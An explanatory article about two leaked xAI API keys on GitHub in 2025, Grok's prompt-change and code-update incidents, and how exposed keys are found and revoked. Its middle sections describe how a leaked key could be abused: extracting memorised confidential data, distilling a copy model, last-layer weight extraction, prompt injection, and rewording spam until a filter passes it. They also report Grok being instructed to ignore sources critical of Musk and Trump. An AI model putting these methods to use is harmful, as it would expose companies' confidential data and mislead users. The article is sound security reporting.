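# Leaked API keys and unauthorized system-prompt changes at xAI

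## xAI, API keys and system prompts: the background

xAI is an American artificial-intelligence company and the developer of Grok, a family of large language models and the chatbot that runs on them. A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to produce more text, and so to answer questions or write code. In 2025 two working keys to xAI's models appeared on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. An xAI employee published the first, and a staffer of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) published the second. Three times in the same year Grok produced slanted or hateful output that xAI put down to changes in the instructions and software around the model. In February and May the company blamed employees who had edited Grok's instructions without authorization. In July it blamed a faulty code update.

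### The company

Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023 and released the first version of Grok that November. Half of the 12 founding team members had left by February 2026, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). People can use Grok through its own app and website or inside X, formerly Twitter. The @grok account on X replies publicly when a user mentions it under a post. The May and July 2025 episodes both took place on that account.

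xAI and X began as separate companies under Musk's control. xAI acquired X's holding company on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, acquired xAI on 2 February 2026. Both dates come from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that SpaceX filed before it sold shares to the public. People familiar with the second deal put xAI's value at $250 billion, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). The company took the name SpaceXAI in July 2026, and that October Musk agreed to a further change, to SpaceXSI, for "super intelligence". The newest name already appears in headlines such as Engadget's *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data*.

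All five events of 2025 happened before SpaceX bought xAI. KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a computer security news site, reported that the first leaked key gave access to private models apparently made for working with internal data from SpaceX, Tesla and X. The timing matters because in March and April 2025 SpaceX and Tesla were xAI's sister companies, with their own shareholders and confidential information.

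xAI was growing very fast at the time, though some measures of that growth are much better than others. The firmest come from SpaceX's prospectus, which reports xAI and X together as one "AI segment". Research and development in that segment cost $186 million in 2023, $1,176 million in 2024 and $5,064 million in 2025. Most of the last jump paid for machines: of the $3,888 million increase, $1,673 million was depreciation on GPUs (the processors that do the bulk of the work in training and running models) and $1,440 million was infrastructure and cloud computing. The remaining $775 million was staff pay and overhead. The segment also spent $12,727 million on capital projects in 2025, more than SpaceX's rocket and satellite-internet businesses put together. Revenue rose far more slowly, by 22%, to $3,201 million, and a good part of that was advertising and subscriptions on X.

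The machines are mainly in and around Memphis, Tennessee. SpaceX says the first cluster of the original data center, Colossus, took 122 days to bring online and the first cluster of its successor, Colossus II, took 91, compared with an industry norm of about two years for a new 100-megawatt site. The comparison somewhat overstates xAI's speed, since the company moved into existing industrial buildings. In *Why SpaceX acquired xAI*, an analysis for investors, Asplund writes that Colossus started with 100,000 GPUs and had 200,000 after another 92 days. By June 2026 the two sites together supplied about one gigawatt of computing power.

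Staff numbers are less certain. Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at x ai?*, which gives estimates based on public professional data, shows new job postings rising from 13 a month in 2024 to 122 a month in 2025. It also lists a headcount of 3,421 for 2025 and 4,657 for 2026. The page describes this as 30.6% growth, but that rate would give a 2026 headcount of about 4,470. Another public count for 2025 is "1,200+". Spending on pay makes it fairly clear that the workforce grew, even though xAI laid off 500 data annotators in September 2025, but no exact headcount is very reliable.

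### How a program calls a model

Most people use Grok by typing into an app, but programs use it through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules that lets one piece of software send requests to another over the internet. xAI opened its API in October 2024, and outside developers use it to build Grok into their own products. The developer's program sends a request to xAI's servers, which run the model and return the answer.

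A typical request contains the name of a model, the text for it to process, and an API key, which is a long random string that xAI issues to an account. The server looks up the key in its records. If the key is valid, the server checks its scope, meaning the models and actions it permits. The server then runs the model, charges the account for the usage, and returns the answer.

An API key is usually the only part of a request that proves who sent it. Some services let an account holder restrict a key to particular network addresses. Without such a restriction, the server treats anyone who has copied the key as its owner. Engineers call credentials such as API keys, passwords and access tokens "secrets".

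Anyone who finds a leaked key to a model has inference access, meaning they can send the model queries and read its answers. They do not get the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that constitute the model. Someone who stole the weights could run the model on other machines indefinitely, whereas a key works only until xAI revokes it. How much harm the finder can do before then depends largely on the key's scope, or which models it can be used with. With a key to models that anyone can buy access to, a stranger can run up a bill at the owner's expense and perhaps get the account suspended. A key to unreleased or internal models is a more serious loss, because the answers may contain information that xAI has not shared outside the company.

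### Repositories, commits and a key in a script

GitHub stores code in repositories. A repository is a folder of files with the history of every saved change. Each saved change, called a commit, records the state of the files, the author, the time and a short description. Programmers make commits on their own computers and then "push" them to GitHub. If a repository is public, anyone on the internet can read and copy its files and history.

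Take an invented developer, Dana, who wants a script that summarizes sales reports. Her first version has these lines in it:

```python
API_KEY = "xai-EXAMPLE-7f3k9"

answer = requests.post(
    MODEL_ADDRESS,
    headers={"Authorization": "Bearer " + API_KEY},
    json={"model": "grok-3", "input": report_text},
)
```

The first line holds the key. The rest sends the report to the model, with the key attached as proof of identity. The word "Bearer" is standard in such requests and means that anyone who has the key can use it. The script works. Dana commits it and pushes it to a public repository so that a colleague can try it, which immediately makes her key public.

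An hour later she sees what she has done. She changes the first line so that the script fetches the key from a setting on her own computer:

```python
API_KEY = os.environ["XAI_API_KEY"]
```

She commits and pushes again, and GitHub now shows the file without the key. But the first commit is still in the history, with the key in plain text, and anyone who copied the repository during that hour has the key as well. Even if Dana deleted the whole repository, xAI's servers would still accept the key, because GitHub and xAI are separate services. The exposure window is the time between the key's publication and the moment it stops working. Dana closes it by revoking the key at xAI, and she issues herself a new one.

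The mistake is so common partly because typing the key straight into the file gets a first result faster. The two versions of the script also run identically, so the programmer has no particular reason to look again.

### How software assembles a reply from Grok

A language model's weights stay fixed between releases. Each time the model runs, it uses those weights and the text that the surrounding software supplies. For a chatbot, that text has several parts.

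Suppose someone posts a photograph of a bridge on X, and another user replies, "@grok when was this built?" Software at xAI picks up the mention and collects the original post and the thread around it. It may also search X and the web for related material, such as posts by a local history account. SpaceX says Grok has access to roughly 350 million posts a day and regards this as one of Grok's main advantages over competitors. The software then joins everything into one long input. This usually begins with the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions on matters such as tone, length and how to treat disputed subjects. The thread, the search results and the user's question follow. The model produces its answer from the whole input, and the Grok account posts it.

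The user in this example wrote one short question and sees one short answer. Most of the model's input was text the user never saw, from xAI and from strangers on X.

A system prompt is ordinary text that the software copies into every request a product receives. If somebody at xAI adds a line such as "Mention the weather where you can" to the @grok account's prompt, its replies about bridges, football and tax law may all end with a remark about rain. Making the edit requires only permission to change the stored text, not a training run or skill in machine learning. Retraining a model takes a good deal of computing and usually the work of many people, any of whom might object. xAI keeps separate prompts for separate products, so a change to the @grok account's prompt need not affect the app. Even so, the audience is large. SpaceX estimates that about 89 million people a month were using Grok's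 AI features at the end of 2025.

An added line can also affect more replies than its author intended. A rule in a conventional program applies only when its condition is met, but every line of a system prompt is part of the input to every reply, relevant or not. The model's training determines how strongly each line affects the answer. An instruction about one subject can therefore surface in answers about another, as readers of X saw in May 2025. Removing the line fixes later replies just as quickly, but posts already published stay up until somebody deletes them.

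The code that assembles the model's input can also alter replies. This upstream code path runs before the model is called, and a fault in it may give the model old instructions or the wrong posts even when the weights and the official prompt are unchanged. xAI gave this explanation for the July 2025 incident. Companies try to limit such risks through change control, the rules and technical barriers that determine who may alter a live system, what review a change needs first, and how the company records and undoes it.

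Leaked API keys and unauthorized system-prompt changes are separate failures. Developers who call Grok through the API normally write their own system prompts, which affect only their own requests. Someone with a stolen inference key can do the same, but cannot use the key to change the instructions behind @grok. An employee who edits those instructions needs write access to the place where xAI stores them, not an API key.

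### The five events of 2025

The events fall within five months, and three of them came within a week of a major release, either Grok 3 on 17 February or Grok 4 on 9 July. The timing is consistent with hurried work around launches, but it proves little, since the second key leaked from a DOGE staffer who had no part in releasing Grok. By public accounts, outsiders first drew attention to the problem each time. Ordinary users did so for the prompt changes and the code update, and GitGuardian did so for the keys. GitGuardian is a company that does secret scanning, the automated search of code for strings that look like credentials. The descriptions of what the two keys gave access to come from KrebsOnSecurity.

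| Date (2025) | What happened | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| About 23 February | A new line in Grok's system prompt told the model to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation | Users who got Grok to display its instructions |
| March–April | A key that an xAI employee had published on GitHub gave access to private models for about two months | GitGuardian |
| 14 May | After a prompt change, @grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa under unrelated posts | Users of X |
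| 7–8 July | After a code update, @grok posted antisemitic replies, some of them praising Hitler | Users of X |
| 13 July | Marko Elez of DOGE published a key to more than four dozen xAI models on GitHub | GitGuardian |

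## The xAI employee's key: what it could open

In early 2025, a member of xAI's technical staff pushed a .env file to a public GitHub repository. These files store the settings a program reads when it starts, and programmers normally don't publish them because they often contain keys. This one contained a key to xAI's API. GitGuardian found it on 2 March 2025 and sent an automated email, among hundreds of others, to the person who had committed the file. The recipient's address ended in x.ai, which suggested that the key was not an ordinary customer's, but nobody at GitGuardian looked into it at the time, and the key continued to work.

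About two months later, Philippe Caturegli, "chief hacking officer" at the security consultancy Seralys, also found the key. He posted about it on LinkedIn and tagged GitGuardian. GitGuardian staff tested the key and found that it was still valid and gave access to far more than a customer's key would. They decided to stop investigating and tell xAI.

GitGuardian took some hours to work out whom to tell. Many organizations list contact details for reporting security problems in a standard file on their website, called security.txt. xAI's main site had no such file, and the one on X's site had expired in January 2024. GitGuardian found a general safety address and wrote to it at 11 a.m. Eastern time on 30 April. Twelve hours later, xAI replied and asked GitGuardian to resubmit the report through its bug bounty on HackerOne, a platform where companies reward outsiders for finding security flaws.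 GitGuardian wanted no reward and objected that this would cause a delay. A few hours later, the repository disappeared from GitHub, with no further word from xAI.

The key was exposed for at least 59 days, from the alert on 2 March to the notice on 30 April. The employee must have published it before the alert, though probably not long before, since GitGuardian scans GitHub continuously. KrebsOnSecurity, which broke the story on 1 May, reported that the repository had been removed but not when xAI revoked the key, which is a separate step. GitGuardian later wrote that xAI revoked the key at about the same time as the repository was removed, so the key was exposed for roughly 60 days.

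For nearly all of that time, the employee was the only person at xAI known to have received a warning. Whether they read it is not publicly known. xAI seems to have shut the key off within a day of a message reaching a company address.

### The key's scope

xAI customers can limit a key by model and by endpoint (a server address that handles one kind of request, such as chat or image generation). According to xAI's *Using Management API*, the permission `api-key:model:grok-4.7` gives a key access to a single model, and `api-key:model:*` gives it access to every model available to the team that owns it. For an outside customer, that means the public catalogue, but for a team inside xAI it could also include models the company was building or testing.

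KrebsOnSecurity reported that the leaked key gave access to at least 60 fine-tuned or private models, in addition to public ones such as grok-2-1212. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller body of text to suit it to a particular job. GitGuardian's email to xAI gave four examples: grok-2.5V, which it described as unreleased; research-grok-2p5v-1018, a development model; and two private models, tweet-rejector and grok-spacex-2024-11-04.

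Nobody outside xAI knows whether the employee chose such a wide scope or whether internal keys came with it. Under the current rules in xAI's *Management API*, a new key can't do anything until somebody grants it permissions. According to SpaceXSI's *Release Notes*, xAI released that interface in June 2025, after this key had leaked, so the rules are poor evidence of how the company issued keys to its own staff that spring.

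### What the model names suggest

An API key can be used to list models as well as query them. xAI's *API Reference* includes "Models" among the ordinary requests that can be made with a key, so anyone holding the leaked key could learn the private models' names without querying them. GitGuardian ended its investigation early, and neither its account nor KrebsOnSecurity's quotes any output from the private models. Much of the public discussion is therefore based on the models' names.

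The last four digits in names such as grok-2-1212 are probably a month and a day, since SpaceXSI dates that model's release to December 2024. On that pattern, research-grok-2p5v-1018 dates from 18 October, presumably in 2024. "2p5v" looks like another spelling of 2.5V, with the V perhaps standing for "vision". These would be experimental versions from between Grok 2 and Grok 3. xAI had already released Grok 3 by the time of GitGuardian's alert, so a rival who studied them would have learned more about the company's past work than about its next product. The tweet-rejector model presumably filtered posts on X. It might have picked out posts to exclude from training data, blocked unsuitable replies by Grok, or done something else.

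The most sensitive name is grok-spacex-2024-11-04, which suggests that xAI fine-tuned a version of Grok on SpaceX material in November 2024. Eric Fourrier of GitGuardian told KrebsOnSecurity that some of the models looked as if they had been tuned on SpaceX data and others on Tesla data. Caturegli also thought the private models were "likely" to have learned from proprietary data, though he saw no indication that the key gave access to user data or federal government data.

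xAI may well have trained the model on SpaceX's documents, but the name would also fit a model set aside for SpaceX's staff without that training, or one tuned on public material about rockets. The published evidence of training on Tesla's data is even thinner, since none of the four names mentions the company. GitGuardian was more cautious in its own write-up, where it said "we can only speculate" about the training data. But Wiz's *xAI leaked API key* (2025), an entry in a cloud-security company's incident database, cites only the KrebsOnSecurity article and presents the fine-tuning on sensitive SpaceX, Tesla and X data as established fact.

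### What a stranger could have done with it

The simplest abuse would have been to use the models for free. According to *X AI API Key*, GitGuardian's reference page for people who handle leaks, xAI does not let owners restrict a key to approved network addresses, so a stranger could have used this one from anywhere. The stolen computing time would not have mattered much to a company with xAI's budget, but the requests would have appeared under the employee's identity, which might have made the theft harder to notice.

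A competitor or a security researcher could also have studied the unreleased models, comparing them with the public versions and looking for prompts that got around their restrictions. If tweet-rejector did screen posts, a spammer with the key could have reworded a message until it passed the filter before posting it on X.

Confidential data is the more serious worry, and extracting it might not have required any special technique. If xAI had tuned grok-spacex-2024-11-04 to answer engineers' questions about SpaceX's procedures, a stranger with an engineer's key could have asked the same questions and received the same answers. GitGuardian warned of this danger when it said that careful querying might reveal the companies' intellectual property.

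Recovering the original documents word for word is harder. The best evidence on Grok comes from *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), in which Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract whole novels from four commercial models through their ordinary APIs. They gave each model the opening words of a book and told it to continue the text exactly. If the reply reproduced enough of the next few words, they kept asking the model to continue until it refused, it announced the end of the book, or they reached their query limit. They then measured how much of the book appeared in the output in long, nearly verbatim stretches.

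Grok 3 reproduced 70.3% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* in this way, without any attempt to bypass its safeguards. The test was close to a best case, because Ahmed and colleagues mainly chose books that another model was already known to have memorized. Even so, most of their attempts, across eleven books still in copyright, recovered 10% or less. A widely read novel also probably appears in training data many times, in full copies and in quotations, whereas an internal memo may appear once.

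A thief seeking company documents would also have had to guess the true opening words of each text, because the method starts from them. The thief would then have had no original to check the output against, whereas the researchers had a printed book. Language models readily invent convincing documents, so a plausible SpaceX memo could have been fake. However, fine-tuning often involves several passes over a small set of texts, which makes memorization more likely, so the results for novels do not establish how much a model tuned on company files would reveal.

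Last, the key could be used to train an imitation of the model. *Protecting Intellectual Property of Language Generation APIs with Lexical Watermark* (2021) describes the standard procedure, in which an attacker sends the target model a large number of queries and trains a substitute on the queries and their answers. The attacker can then run the substitute without paying the original provider, or sell access to it for less.

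Copying a model this way takes many queries. The worked example in xAI's documentation caps a key at 100 queries a minute, and a program running continuously at that rate for 59 days could send about 8.5 million. The employee's key may have had a tighter limit, or none. A narrow filter would be much easier to copy than a general model, because the copy would have to learn only one kind of judgment. Even a good copy would be a different model that behaves similarly, and whoever made it would still not have xAI's weights.

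### Why queries do not give away the weights

Inference access generally does not expose a model's weights, but *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that queries alone could recover the last layer, a small part of the weights, from some commercial models.

Their method depends on the last step of the model's calculation. A language model works with a vocabulary of *l* tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each prompt *p* it computes a list of *h* numbers, *g(p)*, and multiplies this list by a table of weights, **W**, to get a score for every token that might come next:

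scores = **W** · *g(p)*

The table has *l* rows and *h* columns, and *h* is far smaller than *l*. In the LLaMA models, for example, *l* is 32,000 and *h* is between 4,096 and 8,192. Every list of scores is therefore a mixture of the same *h* columns, whatever the prompt. After more than *h* prompts, each new list is a combination of earlier ones. The attacker can determine *h*, the width of the model, by finding where this starts. The same calculation also yields **W**, apart from an unknown linear transformation.

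For two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, recovering the whole layer cost less than $20. For the larger gpt-3.5-turbo, Carlini and colleagues recovered only the width and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost under $2,000 in queries.

The attack recovers only a small part of a model. The last layer holds about 2% of the weights in the 7-billion-weight version of LLaMA and about 0.4% in the 65-billion-weight version. The attack also needs an API that returns token probabilities or lets the user adjust them, and OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to make it harder. Even if xAI's private models had been vulnerable, someone who found the key would have learned only their width and one layer, which is not enough to run them.

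### Could an attacker have "tweaked" Grok?

Carole Winqwist, GitGuardian's chief marketing officer, told KrebsOnSecurity that an attacker with such access could use it for prompt injection, "tweak" the model to serve their own purposes, or try to implant code in the supply chain, meaning the software that other programs and companies rely on.

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that a model will later read, in the hope that the model follows them. An attacker does not need a key to try this against Grok on X, because anyone can write a post that Grok may read. With the key, though, an attacker could have tested such posts in private on closely related models. Winqwist's point is therefore valid but fairly modest.

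Her second claim is wrong if "tweak" means altering a model that other people use, because someone with an inference key cannot use it to change the model's weights or @grok's instructions.

Some APIs let users train models as well as query them. OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job* documents a request that starts training on a file of examples. A stolen key with permission to make that request could be used to train a new model, separate from the one that other customers use. xAI's public API does not appear to have offered fine-tuning. SpaceXSI lists chat, image understanding and image generation among the API's features by April 2025, but not fine-tuning. xAI's engineers may have had internal endpoints that customers never saw, but neither GitGuardian nor Caturegli reported that the leaked key could reach one.

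Planting code in the supply chain would have required permission to change a repository or a published software package. A key for querying a model does not give that permission. An attacker might have found another way in by getting a password or details of an internal system from a private model, but that would have been a second breach, and there is no evidence of one. GitGuardian made neither claim in its later write-up, which described the danger as the disclosure of confidential information.

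### No reported misuse

Neither KrebsOnSecurity nor GitGuardian reported any misuse of the key. This is only weak evidence that there was none, because xAI holds the records that could show whether anyone misused it. KrebsOnSecurity asked xAI for comment and got no response. GitGuardian heard nothing after the referral to HackerOne.

xAI itself may not have been able to reconstruct everything. Under the terms in SpaceXSI's *Security*, the company keeps customers' requests and the model's answers for 30 days by default, in case it needs to investigate abuse, and then deletes them automatically. Those terms date from October 2026, and xAI may have treated its own staff's requests differently in 2025. If the same rule did apply, then by 30 April the text of anything sent before the end of March had already gone, which is about half of the exposure window. Simple counts of usage may last longer.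 A sudden jump in traffic to the SpaceX model would have been a clear warning, but a few dozen careful questions could easily have passed for the employee's own work.

At least two parties, GitGuardian and Caturegli, independently found the key and told others about it, which a finder who meant to use it would not have done.

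## The DOGE staffer's key: access held outside the company

The second leak came about ten weeks after the first ended, and this time a government employee published the key. On 13 July 2025, Marko Elez, a 25-year-old at DOGE who had previously worked for several of Musk's companies, committed a script called agent.py to GitHub that contained a working key to xAI's API. GitGuardian's scanners flagged the key, and Philippe Caturegli, the consultant who had publicized the first leak, emailed Elez. The repository disappeared soon after, but when KrebsOnSecurity (2025) published the story on 14 July, Caturegli said the key still worked.

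Nobody seems to have reported when the key stopped working. Quartz's *A DOGE staffer just leaked access to xAI’s AI brain* described it as still active, and CPO Magazine's *Controversial DOGE Employee Inadvertently Published API Key* gave only its status on 14 July. The key was therefore exposed for at least a day. Caturegli emailed Elez, and KrebsOnSecurity did not mention any separate warning to xAI. The company presumably learned of the leak from the KrebsOnSecurity article at the latest, and it may well have revoked the key within days without announcing it.

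The repository came down much faster than in the spring, but this time the key outlived it.

### What the count of 52 models means

Caturegli said the key gave access to at least 52 of xAI's models, the newest being grok-4-0709, created on 9 July. He probably learned this by using the key to request xAI's list of models. xAI's *Models* says the list gives each model's creation time and includes only the models available to the key used, so another customer's key might have returned a shorter list.

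The one model he named, Grok 4, was already available to any paying customer when Elez published his key. SiliconANGLE (2025), a technology news site, and the programmer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4* (2025), both reported on 10 July, three days earlier, that developers could use it through xAI's API.

Some later coverage described the 52 models incorrectly. Tom's Guide's *A leaked xAI security key could put your data at risk* called them "52 private large language models" and listed grok-4-0709 among them. CPO Magazine described all 52 as still in development. KrebsOnSecurity had made neither claim. It had called the key "private", meaning that Elez should have kept it secret, and other writers may have applied the word to the models instead.

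The other 51 models are harder to judge, because neither Caturegli nor KrebsOnSecurity published their names. Two lists that outside developers used give a rough idea of what xAI sold at the time. An undated guide on Glama, a directory of AI software, gives seven xAI models as "confirmed working", including grok-4-0709. AI SDK's *xAI Grok Provider*, part of the manual for a popular programming toolkit, names eight chat models from before Grok 4. Five models appear on both lists, which leaves ten different ones:

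- one Grok 4 model, grok-4-0709
- four versions of Grok 3, in full and "mini" sizes, each with a "fast" variant
- three Grok 2 models, for text, for reading images and for generating them
- two older test versions, grok-beta and grok-vision-beta

If those ten were the whole public catalogue, at least 42 of the models on Caturegli's list were not on general sale. The figure could be lower, since the toolkit's manual covers only popular models and xAI may have kept other old versions running. The manual would have to omit many such versions to explain the whole gap between ten and 52. Alternative names could also inflate a count (a customer might ask for "grok-4" or "grok-4-latest" and get the same model), but xAI's documentation lists these names within a model's entry, not as separate entries.

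The key was therefore probably privileged, although the evidence is weaker than for the xAI employee's key, for which GitGuardian published the names of private models. The evidence here is a number and Caturegli's remark that the two leaks involved "the same type of sensitive key".

### Where Elez could have got it

Nobody has said publicly who issued the key, when, or for what work. xAI could easily find out, since its API reference says each key has a record of its creation time, the account that created it, its team and its permissions. Anyone holding the key could also request that record, though it identifies people and teams by code, not by name. KrebsOnSecurity did not report the creation date, which would have been informative even without the rest of the record.

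Although the key gave access to grok-4-0709, xAI could have issued it months or years before Grok 4 existed. A key with permission to use all of a team's models would gain access to each new one automatically.

Elez may have kept the key from an earlier job. KrebsOnSecurity did not say which of Musk's companies he had worked for, but an engineer at xAI, or at X after the two companies combined, might have had a legitimate reason to use dozens of internal models. If so, the main failure was xAI's. Companies normally cancel departing employees' credentials by their last day, and a key that still worked in July would mean nobody had done this. It would also help explain why the key still worked after the repository was gone. Elez could delete his own file, but as a former employee he might no longer have been able to sign in to the account that controlled the key.

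Alternatively, xAI may have given Elez the key for his government work, in which case it had a current reason to give him access. KrebsOnSecurity's article on the first leak cited a Reuters report that DOGE had "heavily" used Grok in its work on cutting the federal government, although Reuters could not establish how. Even so, the key gave access to 52 models, and a government user who wants to summarize documents or write code needs only one or two. The fault would then be that xAI gave a customer too much access, which it could have prevented by limiting the key to the models he needed when it created the key.

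The third possibility is an ordinary account that Elez opened and paid for himself. The leak would then be a personal lapse, and the likely damage would be an unexpected bill. xAI would bear little responsibility beyond how quickly it responded. This explanation fits the count of 52 worst, because it requires a public catalogue several times larger than the one outside developers were using.

The count suggests one of the first two explanations, but nothing published so far helps much in choosing between them. A colleague at xAI could also have lent him a key informally, which would mean both excessive access and poor record-keeping.

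### The first leaker was not from DOGE

KrebsOnSecurity's July article contains an error that has since spread. It says "another DOGE employee" had published an xAI key before Elez, in the leak reported in May. The May article it refers to describes that person as a 28-year-old member of xAI's technical staff. GitGuardian's account supports the May article, since its alert went to an address ending in x.ai.

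The mistake may have come from the May article's long discussion of DOGE's use of AI tools on government records. That discussion was background and did not connect the leaker with DOGE. The xAI employee could conceivably have joined DOGE as well, but KrebsOnSecurity offered no evidence of this in July beyond the reference to its earlier story.

Quartz repeated the July wording and called the Elez case the second leak "involving a DOGE employee". CPO Magazine also wrote that a DOGE staffer had leaked an xAI key before.

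With this correction, the two leaks point more to a problem at xAI than to carelessness at DOGE. One key leaked from inside xAI and the other from a government office, but xAI issued both and did not shut off either before outsiders found it. Caturegli told KrebsOnSecurity that repeated exposure of the same type of key was a sign of "a broken security culture". That criticism applies better to xAI than to DOGE, though two cases are limited evidence of a company's culture.

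### The key and the government databases

Elez's government work made the leak national news. Federal agencies had given him access to sensitive databases at the Social Security Administration, the Treasury and Justice departments, and the Department of Homeland Security. KrebsOnSecurity also cited a Washington Post report that he had gained access to the US immigration courts' case system. These databases hold personal and financial records on a very large number of people.

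The xAI key did not give access to any of the agencies' databases, because those require separate credentials. No report says that the key exposed government data or that agent.py contained any.

The script's name suggests an AI agent, a program in which a model carries out a task in several steps, often by reading files or running other software, but nothing published about the script shows what it was for. If Elez was using such a program on government records, those records would have gone to xAI as part of his requests, raising questions about whether he was allowed to send them. A stranger with the key would ordinarily have seen the answers to their own queries, not to his.

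Caturegli made a different argument, that a developer who can't keep an API key private may be handling more sensitive information just as badly. Elez's record offers some support for this. A lawsuit over DOGE's access to Treasury systems revealed that he had sent unencrypted personal information in breach of the department's policy. CPO Magazine reported that he had emailed spreadsheets of it to two other DOGE staffers. This is a fair reason to worry about how much access the agencies gave him, but it is not evidence that the July leak exposed their data.

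### Grok's spread through the Defense Department

On 14 July, the day the leak became public, xAI announced that the Defense Department would begin using Grok under a contract worth up to $200 million. Grok had made antisemitic posts on X less than a week earlier, and the key to xAI's models that Elez, a government employee, had published still worked. Elez has no known connection with the contract.

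Grok's role in the department has grown since then, mostly over the objections of Democratic senators. In February 2026, six of them, led by Jon Ossoff, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about Grok's use on the department's networks. Jewish Insider's *Senate Democrats question Pentagon’s use of Grok AI given record of antisemitism* (2026) reported that they were mainly concerned about antisemitic and sexual content, but also asked how the department would keep its data private.

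Later that month Axios reported that xAI and the Pentagon had agreed on the use of Grok in classified systems. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the agreement on 15 March. She cited a Wall Street Journal report that the National Security Agency had found security concerns specific to Grok in a classified review. According to the same report, people who had reviewed Grok for government use found it unusually susceptible to "data poisoning", in which false or manipulated data corrupts the data a model depends on. Warren also pointed out that hundreds of thousands of private Grok conversations had appeared in Google's search results in 2025.

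Warren asked for a copy of the agreement and details of the safeguards against leaks and cyberattacks. She also asked whether the department had tested Grok as it tests other purchases, and whether it had required fixes for the problems raised by the NSA and the General Services Administration. She set a deadline of 30 March. The NSA's review is classified and known publicly only through anonymous accounts in the press, so it is hard to tell how serious the findings were. Warren did not mention either leaked key, although both are relevant to her question about whether xAI could be trusted with access to sensitive systems.

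The department went ahead, and on 1 May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI technology on its classified networks. One was SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. The agreements cover networks at the department's Impact Levels 6 and 7. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, Level 6 is for information classified up to secret and Level 7 is for highly restricted classified data.

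A repeat of Elez's mistake would probably do less direct damage on classified networks, because they are separate from the public internet. A stranger who found such a network's key on GitHub would have no way to connect and use it. An insider with network access could still misuse a key with too wide a scope, and so could a former contractor whose access nobody had cancelled. The unanswered questions about Elez's key therefore apply to this work too.

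In another letter to Hegseth, on 6 July, Warren (2026) complained that the department had disclosed almost nothing about the contracts except that they permitted all "lawful operational use". She requested the full text of all eight contracts and asked how xAI's February agreement differed from the May ones. That request suggests that she had still not received the copy she asked for in March. She wrote that the department had given no contract details despite earlier requests from Congress, but she was citing a different letter of hers, from 23 March, not the one about Grok. She also wrote to the heads of seven technology companies, and all replies were due by 20 July.

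On 31 August the department added Grok and a version of ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its internal portal for commercial AI tools. MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil* reports that more than 1.7 million of the department's more than 3 million personnel have used the portal since December 2025. The Grok product, Grok for Government, comes from Starshield AI, which takes its name from SpaceX's business with government customers. The department has cleared it for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified information. Users can keep long-running projects in it and save "playbooks" that record how their office does things, so the service may come to hold a good deal of the department's working knowledge. They log on through the portal, so most of them should never need to handle an API key.

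The Pentagon appears to have published no reply to Warren's March or July letters. Its closest thing to a public answer came on the day of the launch, when an unnamed official responded to questions from Brandi Vincent for *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). The official said the department wanted to avoid depending on a single supplier and was "moving at wartime speed", but did not discuss the NSA's concerns or how xAI controls access to its models.

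## How exposed keys are found and shut off

In both leaks a scanner found the key, and the early warnings went to the person who had published it. That person could delete the file or the repository, but only xAI or someone signed in to the account that owned the key could disable it. Controls can act at several points between the original mistake and the final search of the logs, and some would have shortened these two leaks far more than others.

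### Before the key is public

The key was in a .env file, so the xAI employee may well have kept it out of the code itself, as Dana did in the second version of her script. The mistake was committing the file. Programmers guard against that with an ignore file, which lists files for the version-control software to leave out of commits. They can also install a check that runs before each commit and refuses anything that looks like a key. Both work well once set up, but a programmer in a hurry can skip the check with one command-line option.

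GitHub's push protection checks code as it arrives and rejects any push containing a string that matches one of its patterns for secrets, as GitHub's *Secret scanning expands default pattern and push protection support* (2025) explains. ITPro's *Everything you need to know about GitHub’s new push protection changes* reports that GitHub made this the default for public repositories. Programmers can still override the block. More importantly for xAI, the check covers only the kinds of key that GitHub has a pattern for.

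### Who finds it, and whom they tell

Scanners read new public commits and pick out strings that match the format of a known type of key. xAI's keys are easy to recognize because they begin with "xai-". In the sample on GitGuardian's reference page, 80 letters and digits follow that prefix. The page lists a frequency of ten such keys per million commits. After finding a match, a scanner may send a harmless request to check whether the key works.

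Thieves can also search for exposed keys. Security researchers who publish working cloud-computing keys as bait have seen strangers try them within minutes. Those keys are unusually attractive because a thief can use them to rent machines at the owner's expense, so a key to a language model may draw less interest. Still, a defense that takes days will probably be too late against someone already looking for keys.

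Who receives an alert matters at least as much as how quickly it arrives. Since 2017, GitGuardian has run a free service that emails the person who made the commit. GitHub's *About secret scanning patterns* describes two main kinds of alert for a key that is already public. User alerts appear in the repository's security tab, where the people responsible for the code can see them, while partner alerts go directly to the company that issued the key.

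A partner alert is much more useful when the author is asleep, has changed jobs, or ignores automated email, but the issuer still has to decide how to respond. GitHub (2024) announced in August that it would forward exposed keys to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which would revoke them and tell their owners. Resend, an email service for developers, keeps more discretion and may revoke a key or notify administrators, according to GitHub's *Improvements to secret scanning and public monitoring* (2026).

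### Shutting it off

Deleting the repository leaves the key working and may not remove every copy from GitHub. Other users may have made a "fork", a copy of the repository under their own account, and forks of a public repository remain after the original is deleted.

The owner therefore has to shut off the key through xAI. SpaceXSI lets customers disable a key reversibly, delete it permanently, or "rotate" it, which replaces the secret string and permanently invalidates the old one. xAI's *Accounts and Authorization* includes a request for checking whether a key has reached each of the company's inference clusters, the groups of machines that run its models. A cancellation presumably has to reach every cluster too, so it may not take effect everywhere at once.

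Owners hesitate to revoke a key partly because every program that used it will need a new one. If nobody knows which programs depend on the key, the quickest way to find out is to revoke it and see which ones stop working.

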